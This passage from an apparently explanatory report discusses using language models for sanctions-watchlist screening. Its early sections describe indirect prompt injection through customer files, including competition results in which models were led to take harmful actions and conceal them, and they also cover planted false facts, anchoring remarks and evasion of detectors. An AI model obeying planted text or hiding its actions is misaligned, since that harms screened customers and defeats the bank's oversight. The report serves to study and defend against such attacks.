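The rule's drawback is that it also ignores useful text, such as the job titles that made it possible to tell the councillors from Schlins and Schruns apart. A bank could add a field for job titles, but it would have to know in advance that they mattered and estimate how often they differ between records of the same person.

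### Text taken as an instruction

A language model receives the bank's policy and the customer's file as one sequence of text, and it can treat part of the file as policy. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models through material the models processed. An attempt counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action and concealed it. Of more than 271,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Model family and training method mattered more to the success rate than general ability did.

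*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of similar attacks, found a higher average success rate of 19.6% when a model judged the outcome and 15.4% when fixed checks did. Planted text also made models worse at their assigned tasks. GPT-4o-mini's task completion score, for example, fell from 77.5% to 62.6%.

Neither test gives the rate a bank should expect. The competitors could see the whole conversation and adjust their wording, whereas a bank's customer sees almost nothing. But even at a rate as low as 0.5% per attempt, someone who could make a hundred independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

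One defence is to mark the file as data and tell the model never to follow instructions inside the marks. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested this on 104 synthetic résumés, using a simple program in place of a language model. Marking alone stopped every attack, while filters that removed suspicious text left 16.7% of attacks effective. However, the program was written to follow only instructions outside the marks, so the defence could hardly fail. A real language model also reads the marked text and may still follow instructions in it.

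Another defence is to search the file for planted instructions first. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven specialised detectors on 683 ordinary commercial contracts. The detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 92%, and the one with no false alarms was no better than chance at telling an altered contract from the original. The detector that best told them apart wrongly flagged 15% of the clean contracts. At that rate, if one customer file in a thousand contained planted text, the detector would raise about 150 false alarms for each real case. Notes in bank files are usually shorter than contracts, so the rate might differ.

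General language models did much better as detectors. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the clean contracts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged few of them, but it also flagged 80% of the contracts that contained a harmless request addressed to AI reviewers. When Opus checked the contracts Haiku flagged, they caught 90% of the planted instructions with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. This is encouraging, but the detector has to read the same hostile text and could be misled too.

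A bank can also limit what a successful attack achieves. If the model may return only "same", "variant" or "different" for a name, and a program makes the decision, planted text cannot make the model release money. It can still make the model answer "different", which may be enough for a listed person to pass the check. The comparison of dates should therefore not depend on the model, and Huyut would leave it to a fixed rule.

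Passing only extracted fields to the model removes most of the free text. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) warns that this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because someone can put crafted text inside a field. A program can reject a date of birth that is not a date, but it cannot be nearly as strict about names. The paper adds that a regulated firm must be able to find any decisions that an injection has altered. For example, an American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the real reason, and an injection could make the stated reason false. A bank therefore needs to keep the exact text the model read.

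### False statements offered as evidence

People who plant text seem to prefer false facts to instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden text in about 1%. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. Sanctioned people have different aims from job applicants, so the proportions may differ for them, but they too have an obvious reason to supply false details.

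Marking a file as data does not help here, because the model is supposed to use the data. Zhang and colleagues could find hidden text by comparing what a person sees on the page with what software extracts from it. This comparison misses a false statement in plain view, because the statement appears in both versions. In the contract test, some passages claimed that lawyers had already settled the question under review. The specialised detectors were almost useless against these passages, but language models caught some. For a simple false statement, Heimann and colleagues recommend checking the answer against its source.

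A statement can have a match weight, as a field does. The table applies invented probabilities to the customer who had two agreeing names and a 45% chance of being the listed man.

| Evidence that he is someone else | Chance of finding it if he is the listed man | Chance if he is not | New probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial in a biography he wrote | 30% | 10% | 71% |
| An unsigned note in the bank's file | 5% | 20% | 17% |
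| A different date of birth, confirmed by the registry | 0.1% | 99% | 0.08% |

The denial makes a match more likely, because a man on the watchlist has more reason to publish one than a man who isn't. A model that simply believed the denial would lower its estimate when it should raise it. Only the registry's answer brings the probability of a match close to the 0.02% at which the bank would clear the man without further review.

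Language models do not reliably weigh sources this way. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models whether answers relied on internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The models could often work this out from the two documents' titles, dates and summaries. The researchers then added a line from an official-looking register that listed replaced standards as still in force because some of its entries were missing. The table shows how many of 24 such errors each model caught.

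| Model | Documents only | With the faulty register | With the same line marked as an unverified note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 |

Marking the line as unverified helped three of the models a great deal, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 valid standards from the documents alone, none when the register looked official, and 10 when the line looked unverified. It therefore seems to have stopped using the register instead of giving it a sensible weight.

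A true statement was similarly harmful. Even when the line was limited to the fact that no replacement was on record, Gemini caught just 6 of the 24. The closest equivalent in a bank would be an entry such as "no sanctions link found" from an incomplete commercial database. A model might rely on that entry and overlook the passport it was given.

OpenSanctions relies mainly on official pages and links facts to their sources, so that an auditor can trace a decision. That helps, but an official page may carry a biography written by the person it describes. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) required a model to cite evidence for its claims about synthetic money-laundering alerts. Their system scored 98% for valid citations but 88% for whether the evidence supported the claims. Even when the cited evidence supports a claim, the source itself can be false.

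A safer rule is that free text may prompt a question but may not clear anyone. If Mr Haddad's file contains a remark that he was born in Bradford, the bank should ask for his birth certificate and base its decision on that. The rule does not stop a listed person who has convincing false papers.

### Remarks that suggest an answer

Text can mislead the model without being false or giving it an order. An analyst may have honestly written that a customer seemed evasive, but that remark is not evidence about who the customer is. An earlier system may have scored the match at 87, but if that score was based on the same two names the model is about to compare, using it counts the same evidence twice.

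Such remarks strongly affect models. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts, with and without a note that contained a low, randomly chosen earlier score. Across 192,000 attempted ratings, seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw the note.

The same researchers gave GPT-4.1 real marketing messages that an older program had already sorted into compliance categories. When they showed it a wrong earlier label on 219 messages, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%, and it adopted the wrong label for 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without seeing a label. The older program had misclassified another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these by itself, but only 11% when shown the program's answer.

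Ordinary reports that contain no earlier answer can also shift decisions. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked eight models to choose between a more and a less cautious action in 24 workplace situations. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious action 50% of the time, but under 1% of the time after reading an account of failures. Such an account might justify some caution, so their shopping test is more informative. Stated rules made one product the correct choice, and the added reviews covered only irrelevant features. Praise for the wrong product raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, and criticism of that product also raised it, by 17. If watchlist models behave similarly, a note that mentions the arms dealer only to dismiss the resemblance could still make a match seem likelier.

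Telling a model to ignore the remarks is a weak defence. *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025) found that misleading hints swayed a model's judgement of a writer's native language even when it was told to disregard them. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, a warning removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages but did not reduce the effect in a separate rating test. Zheng and colleagues found that a reminder to read critically reduced the effect of failure reports by about 37%, partly because it made the models more cautious even without the reports. Delivering the text as tool output, separate from the user's message, did not reliably remove the effect either.

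Misleading information in a file can also sway people. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed members of the public a photograph of a robber and three possible matches, each with a randomly assigned life story. None of the three was the robber. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man described as having similar past convictions, 26% the man described as being in prison at the time of the robbery, and 23% the man described as a military veteran.

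Forensic scientists have a procedure for this called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners do not see information that is irrelevant to the task, and they see relevant information in order, starting with what is most objective and least likely to bias them. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who studies the questioned document before seeing the suspect's writing. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI's adoption of a more linear approach to its misidentification of a man named Mayfield from a fingerprint, in which circular reasoning played a part. An examiner who studies the suspect's print first may start to find its features in a blurred print from the scene.

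A bank could follow the same order:

1. Read the customer's details from the documents before looking at the list entry, so that the listed date cannot influence how anyone reads a smudged digit.
2. Compare the identifiers with the entry and record the answer.
3. Reveal the remaining text, and record any change to the answer with the reason for it.

This is easier with a model than with a person, because a new session contains only what the bank puts in it. The bank should not ask the model to reconcile the two answers by itself. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models judged disputes between a user and someone else after each received the answer of a copy that had not been told which side was the user's. They followed that answer in 85% and 79% of cases, but some favouritism towards the user remained.

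*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model in which the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads an examiner to accept weaker evidence as a match. This is a reason to doubt critics of the procedure, who argue that context makes decisions more accurate. An analyst's suspicion may still carry information. If so, the bank can measure how often suspicions precede true matches and give them their own match weight, instead of letting each reader decide how much they count.

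### Deciding with and without the text

Barach counted an attack as successful only if the same résumé got a different outcome with the planted text than without it, and Zheng and colleagues also compared answers with and without added material. A bank could routinely make this comparison as an invariance check. The model decides each alert once from the identifiers alone and once, in a new session, with the free text added. If the answer changes but no identifying fact has, the alert goes to a human reviewer.

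Without any free text, the right answer for Mr Haddad is still to escalate. The table shows what could happen when the bank adds different texts.

| Text in the file | Model's answer with the text | New identifying fact? | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction | Clear | No | Escalates and reports the text |
| A biography denying any arms dealing | Clear | No | Escalates |
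| A remark that he seemed evasive | Match | No | Escalates |
| A note that his passport gives Bradford as his birthplace | Clear | Yes | Checks the passport, then decides again with that fact alone |

The check also handles useful descriptions that don't fit any field. If a biography shows that two politicians represented different provinces, and this changes the model's answer, a person considers whether one man could have held both posts.

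The check should cost little. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 alerts have suggestive text in the file, including five of the 100 that concern listed people, and that the text changes one answer in ten, about the rate at which GPT-4.1 adopted wrong labels. Reviewing the 50 changed answers at £20 each would cost £1,000, and the bank would also pay for a second run of the model. Without the check, if the bank used the answers given with the text and the text pushed listed people's cases towards clearance, it would clear an average of 0.5 listed people, at an expected cost of £50,000.

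Some answers change by chance. At the 0.4% rate that Gopal and colleagues measured, 10,000 alerts would produce 40 needless escalations. Running the identifiers-only version twice would show how much of the change is noise. The bank should compare scores as well as decisions, because text can change a probability substantially without moving it across a threshold.

A program should decide whether the text contains a new identifying fact by comparing its dates, places and document numbers with those already on file. If a model extracts these details, planted text could mislead it too, so the program should confirm that each value appears word for word in the source. A false date of birth would still count as a new fact, and the document check would have to catch it.

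A model that escalates everything would pass the invariance check, so the bank also needs to change an identifying fact in an invented file and confirm that the answer changes. Torres and colleagues ran this kind of test on money-laundering alerts, removing or altering key facts to see whether the decision and its stated reasons changed sensibly. Their best system scored 0.76 out of 1. No one has published a test of the combined procedure on watchlist alerts.

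### Clearing one person or flooding the reviewers

Text that gets a listed person cleared needs to work only once, and it leaves nothing in the review queue to notice. Sending unexplained changes to a human reviewer prevents this, but it lets anyone who can write in many files trigger needless reviews. Five thousand of these at £20 each would cost £100,000, as much as one missed match, and every innocent customer under review would have to wait.

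Tired reviewers could cost more. Suppose they normally miss 1% of the listed people who reach them but miss 5% when too many cases arrive at once. With 100 listed people in the queue, four more would get through, at a cost of £400,000.

The bank can at least notice when misleading text floods its files, especially if the same wording appears in many of them. It can treat those files as one incident and rely on the decisions made from identifiers alone while it investigates. Customers already cleared by a verified date of birth would then not be delayed by text someone else wrote.

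Poor detectors can raise many false alarms even when there is no attacker. Heimann and colleagues found that up to 97% of the variation in a detector's scores came from which contract it was reading, not from the text they had inserted. The same customers, such as those with unusually long or oddly formatted files, could therefore face a delay at every check.

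## When a mistaken match reaches a person

Some people already face delays at one check after another. Sean Byrne, who lives in Ireland, shares his name with an entry on a US government list, and at least three companies have stopped him because of it.

### A "full" match with an almost empty entry

In *The Other Sean Byrne Doesn't Exist*, Byrne (2026) describes how Apple refused him access to App Store Connect, the site where developers manage their apps. Apple wrote that his information "fully matches one or more restricted parties" on a government list. Apple already had his passport, and he replied with his full name, Sean Joseph Byrne, and his driver's licence. He also explained that he had never lived at the listed address and asked Apple to pass the case to its sanctions staff. Apple had not answered when he published his account on 14 August 2026.

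This is only his account. Apple appears to have made no public comment and has not explained how it reached the decision, so the case is not evidence about language models.

The entry comes from the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports. It contains very little information. OpenSanctions has a copy with the same name, address and country, listed under a general type that can refer to either a person or a company.

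| Detail | Mr Byrne | List entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sean Joseph Byrne | Sean Byrne | Compatible, but a common name |
| Country | Ireland | Ireland | Agrees |
| Address | Never lived in County Sligo, by his account | Cloonmull House, Drumcliffe, County Sligo | Conflicts |
| Date of birth | In his passport | None | Nothing to compare |
| Passport number | In his passport | None | Nothing to compare |

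A passport often settles a case like this, but this entry has no date or number that could conflict with the passport. The address was the only listed detail that counted against a match.

Suppose 500 men in Ireland are called Sean Byrne and one of them is the listed man. Each then has a 0.2% chance of being him. People move house, so suppose also that three in ten listed people would show no link to their listed address. The address conflict then lowers the 0.2% to 0.06%. With the costs used earlier, that is slightly too high to clear him without a review but far below the 99% needed to treat him as the listed man, so the correct answer at that point was "unresolved".

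A reviewer who looked into the entry could have lowered the 0.06% further. In 2009, American prosecutors charged a Sean Byrne as commercial manager of Mac Aviation, an Irish company accused of illegally exporting aircraft equipment to Iran. According to Byrne, the company was a father and son who signed documents with invented names to make it look bigger. Prosecutors replaced the indictment in 2010, dropping the charges against Sean Byrne and repeatedly describing the name as an alias. The listed address was the home of one of the two men. If there is only a 5% chance that a separate man ever stood behind the name, the 0.06% falls to 0.003%, which is low enough to clear the customer. His passport does help with this step, because it shows that the name is his own rather than an alias.

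Unusually, the best evidence here was about the list entry and not the customer, and it was public.

The search worked as it should, since an identical name and the same country should trigger an alert. The failure came afterwards when, by Byrne's account, Apple treated what OFSI would call a name match as proof of identity and did not respond to his evidence. "Fully" may have meant only that every field Apple compared agreed, which can easily happen when it compares little more than a name.

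Two other companies handled the same alert better. Nasdaq stopped a sale of his shares, told him the alert was probably a false positive, asked about Mac Aviation and requested proof of his California address. The sale then went through. The delivery company DHL asked for his passport and released his parcel. It also wanted a copy of his passport before it would forward a hat. But each company started its checks from the beginning.

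Apple has been penalised for the opposite error: OFAC found that it had failed to notice when one of its app developers was added to the sanctions list. According to FreightWaves' *Apple dinged $466,912 for US sanctions violations*, Apple could have faced a penalty of $74 million, and it changed its screening tool to catch more variations in spelling and capital letters. The law firm Duane Morris reports that OFSI later fined an Irish Apple company over payments to a sanctioned business and held it responsible even though an outside screening provider had failed. Nothing connects these penalties to Mr Byrne's case, but a company with this history has good reason to fear missed matches more than false ones.

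### The birth dates in the credit report

Sergio Ramirez, the car buyer who learned in 2011 that he was on a "terrorist list", had much stronger evidence in his favour. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), describes how TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit agencies, added an alert to a credit report whenever the person's first and last names resembled a pair of names on OFAC's list. Its report on Mr Ramirez named two supposed matches, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, but gave his own birth year as 1976.

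Anyone who compared those dates could have seen that neither man was the customer. The salesman refused to check and sold the car to Mr Ramirez's wife instead.

TransUnion could have made the comparison itself. It required at least one identifier besides the name for tax liens and bankruptcies, and used names alone only for the OFAC alerts. It could not show that any of these alerts was correct. In August 2010, another appeal court had upheld a verdict for Sandra Cortez, whom TransUnion had matched with a listed woman born 27 years after her. In October 2010, OFAC had warned TransUnion that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent people.

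TransUnion then required names to match exactly, which reduced its false-positive rate (presumably the share of people it wrongly flagged) from about 5% to about 0.5%. It also replaced "match" with "potential match" in its alerts, although the report that the car dealer received three months later still had the old wording. The new label was more accurate, but it gave a dealer no reason to look at the dates.

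Mr Ramirez also had trouble finding out what to correct. The Treasury sent him to TransUnion, whose staff repeatedly told him that his report contained no alert. TransUnion then posted him a copy that left out the alert but included instructions for disputing errors. The next day it posted a separate letter that called his name a potential match but didn't explain how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday abroad, and TransUnion removed the alert only after he had consulted a lawyer and written to the company.

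TransUnion had sent the same kind of letter to 8,184 other people, and he sued on behalf of them all. The Ninth Circuit upheld damages of about $4,900 each. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4, holding that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court. Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* explains that this removed the award for 6,332 people whom TransUnion had flagged only in its own files. Lenders or other potential creditors had requested reports on the remaining 1,853. The Los Angeles Times reports that Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given everyone in the class a right to sue.

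Damages matter to the thresholds because they make the company pay for part of the customer's loss. Before the Supreme Court ruled, each false alert in this group would have cost TransUnion about $4,900. If only the 1,853 received that sum, the average cost per alert across the group would be about $1,100. A company that sets its upper threshold by its own costs would therefore accept weaker evidence after the ruling, although the risk to the people it flags is the same.

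### A candidate taken for an answer

Face-recognition searches have led to the same mistake, with worse consequences. In 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the police's main evidence against his alibi was a software match between an image of the suspect and his photo. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit against the police department. CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

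A face search ranks photos by similarity, so it can put somebody at the top even if the culprit is not in the collection. A larger collection is more likely to contain a stranger who looks very like him. The top result, like an alert, is therefore a candidate for investigation. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, criticises police for treating such candidates as probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate independently. Checking Mr Dillon's alibi, one such lead, would have produced evidence that did not depend on his face.

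Name matches need the same caution. OFAC warns that using its *Sanctions List Search* tool is no substitute for due diligence, and it declines to recommend any particular match score.

### Deciding before seeing the score

The salesman and the police both had evidence against the match but gave more weight to the machine's result. Stewart and Kukucka's face experiment, in which invented life stories swayed people's choices, also tested this kind of deference. In a second task, participants again compared a culprit's photo with three candidates, each with a randomly assigned high, medium or low confidence score. They most often picked the man with the high score and also rated his face most similar to the culprit's.

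The similarity ratings are the more worrying result, because they suggest that the score changed how the faces looked to people. A reviewer affected this way may sincerely report that they checked the match independently. The participants were members of the public, and bank analysts might be less swayed by the score. But the reviewers in Boyd and colleagues' test may have deferred to low match weights in the same way.

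Even moderate deference to the model can undo much of the benefit of a review. Suppose a model wrongly marks 1,000 innocent customers as matches, and a reviewer working alone would catch 90% of these errors. If the reviewer simply accepts the model's answer in one case out of three, they catch only 60%, and the number of innocent customers treated as listed people rises from 100 to 400.

The obvious remedy is to hide the model's answer and score, like any other suggestive remark in the file, until the reviewer has recorded a decision. This should help, because a hidden score cannot influence the reviewer's first answer. It cannot remove all influence, since an alert already suggests a match, and an escalated case suggests one more strongly.

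A bank can test whether its reviewers catch more false matches when they record their own answer before seeing the model's. It would add 200 invented, innocent customers whom the model had wrongly marked as matches to the review queue. For a random half, reviewers would see the model's answer at the start, and for the other half only after recording their own. If they caught 60 of the 100 errors in the first half and 90 of the 100 in the second, deciding first would have improved detection by 30 percentage points, give or take about 11. The bank could also use these records to count how often reviewers abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the model's.

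How often reviewers agree with the model cannot replace this test, because a 99% approval rate could mean that the model is very good or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

### What European law will require

The European Union will require more than a person's signature on an automated decision. Article 76(5) of its anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024, applies to banks from 10 July 2027. It allows them to use automated processes and AI systems for decisions about customers on three conditions:

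1. The system may process only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's rules on customer due diligence.
2. There must be "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. Its purpose is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate.
3. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and may challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity.

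The second condition covers favourable decisions as well as refusals. If a model cleared Mr Haddad's alert and a bank in the EU then opened his account without anyone looking at the case, the bank might be in breach. It could argue that a person made the decision and that clearing the alert was only a step towards it, but that argument would be weak if the person never saw the alert. Banks may therefore miss some of the savings from automatic clearance when they take on new customers. Article 76(5) does not expressly mention freezing an existing customer's money, which may be the most harmful result of a false match.

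It also does not define "meaningful". The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to human intervention in decisions made solely by automated means. According to Cutter Consortium's *Explain Yourself*, regulators applying that law expect the reviewer to weigh all the relevant data and to have the competence and authority to overturn the result. By that standard, a reviewer needs the customer's documents, the full list entry and the power to lift a restriction, not just two names and the model's verdict.

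According to Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, the anti-money-laundering regulation covers banks, insurers, crypto companies, lawyers, estate agents and some others. An app store does not obviously belong to any of these groups, so Article 76 might not have helped Mr Byrne with Apple. The GDPR might have helped him if software alone had made the decision.

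Article 73 limits the right to an explanation. A bank must not tell a customer that it has reported a suspicion or is preparing to, or that it is or may be analysing possible money laundering or terrorist financing. It can normally explain that the customer's name and birth year resemble an entry on a public list without revealing any of this. If the same case also raises a suspicion of money laundering, staff need to know which facts they may disclose.

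The EU has a stricter rule for faces. The AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2024) covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually without their involvement. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, so it may not apply in some cases where a mistake leads to an arrest.

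It does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer, like a second model, adds little if both make the same mistakes. Showing both reviewers the same high score before they decide can easily lead them to the same error. The AI Act does not require two reviewers for name matches, but a bank could adopt the rule for its most serious step, such as freezing an account.

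### What an escalation note must contain

When an analyst or a model escalates an alert, the next person to handle it depends on the information sent with it. The customer needs much of the same information to correct a mistake. Mr Haddad's case shows what each of them should receive.

| Part of the note | For the investigator | For Mr Haddad |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Possible match, not decided | The same |
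| List entry | The full entry, with the date of the list | The name of the list and the entry |
| What agrees | The names are variants, and the birth year is the same | The same, in plain words |
| What is missing | The entry has no day or month of birth and no passport number; the bank has no birthplace for the customer | The bank does not know where he was born |
| What could settle it | A birth certificate, or more information about the listed man | A request for the birth certificate |
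| Earlier answers | The model's version, answer and score, hidden until the investigator has recorded a decision | That software took part and that a person will decide |
| Effect so far | The application is on hold | The same |
| Next step | Who may decide, and by when | When to expect an answer, and how to challenge it |

The line on missing details is the easiest to leave out, but without it, an investigator who reads that the name and year agree may mistake the lack of a conflict for evidence of a match. In Mr Byrne's case, that line would have shown that no birth date could settle the question, and that someone should research the entry instead of asking him for another document.

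The separate fields that Huyut had his models fill in would suit such a note. But the models described the date correctly in only 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, so more than one note in a hundred would have misinformed the investigator about something a simple rule can calculate. So a program should fill in the comparisons wherever it can. The model's judgement is more useful for the names, where the note should give the model's reason, such as "Sameer is a common spelling of Samir".

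The score in the note also needs a label. "87" could be a similarity between two names, a model's stated confidence or a calibrated probability, and an investigator would be right to treat these very differently. If the bank has never checked the score against known outcomes, the label should be "ranking score".

Any report of suspicion belongs in a separate record, so that staff can give the customer his part of the note without revealing the report. That part should come in the same message as the instructions for challenging the match. Mr Ramirez received the two in separate envelopes, on different terms, and could not tell whether the problem still existed.

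After clearing someone, the bank should store its reason and the version of the list entry it compared them with, or the same alert will return at the next check. Byrne recalls an extreme case from 2006, when the television programme *60 Minutes* brought together twelve men called Robert Johnson who all had trouble boarding flights. The name on the watchlist was another man's alias, and airline staff had no birth date to compare with theirs. A senior FBI official said anyone with that name would have the same trouble every time they tried to check in.

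A stored clearance would have spared each of them most of the later delays at the same airline. It should apply only to the verified customer and that list entry, and it should lapse if the entry gains a new detail, such as a birth date. Under Article 77 of the EU regulation, a bank must keep its customer due diligence records for five years after the relationship ends or after it refuses the customer, and then normally delete the personal data. A customer who returned after that would have to prove again that he was not the man on the list.
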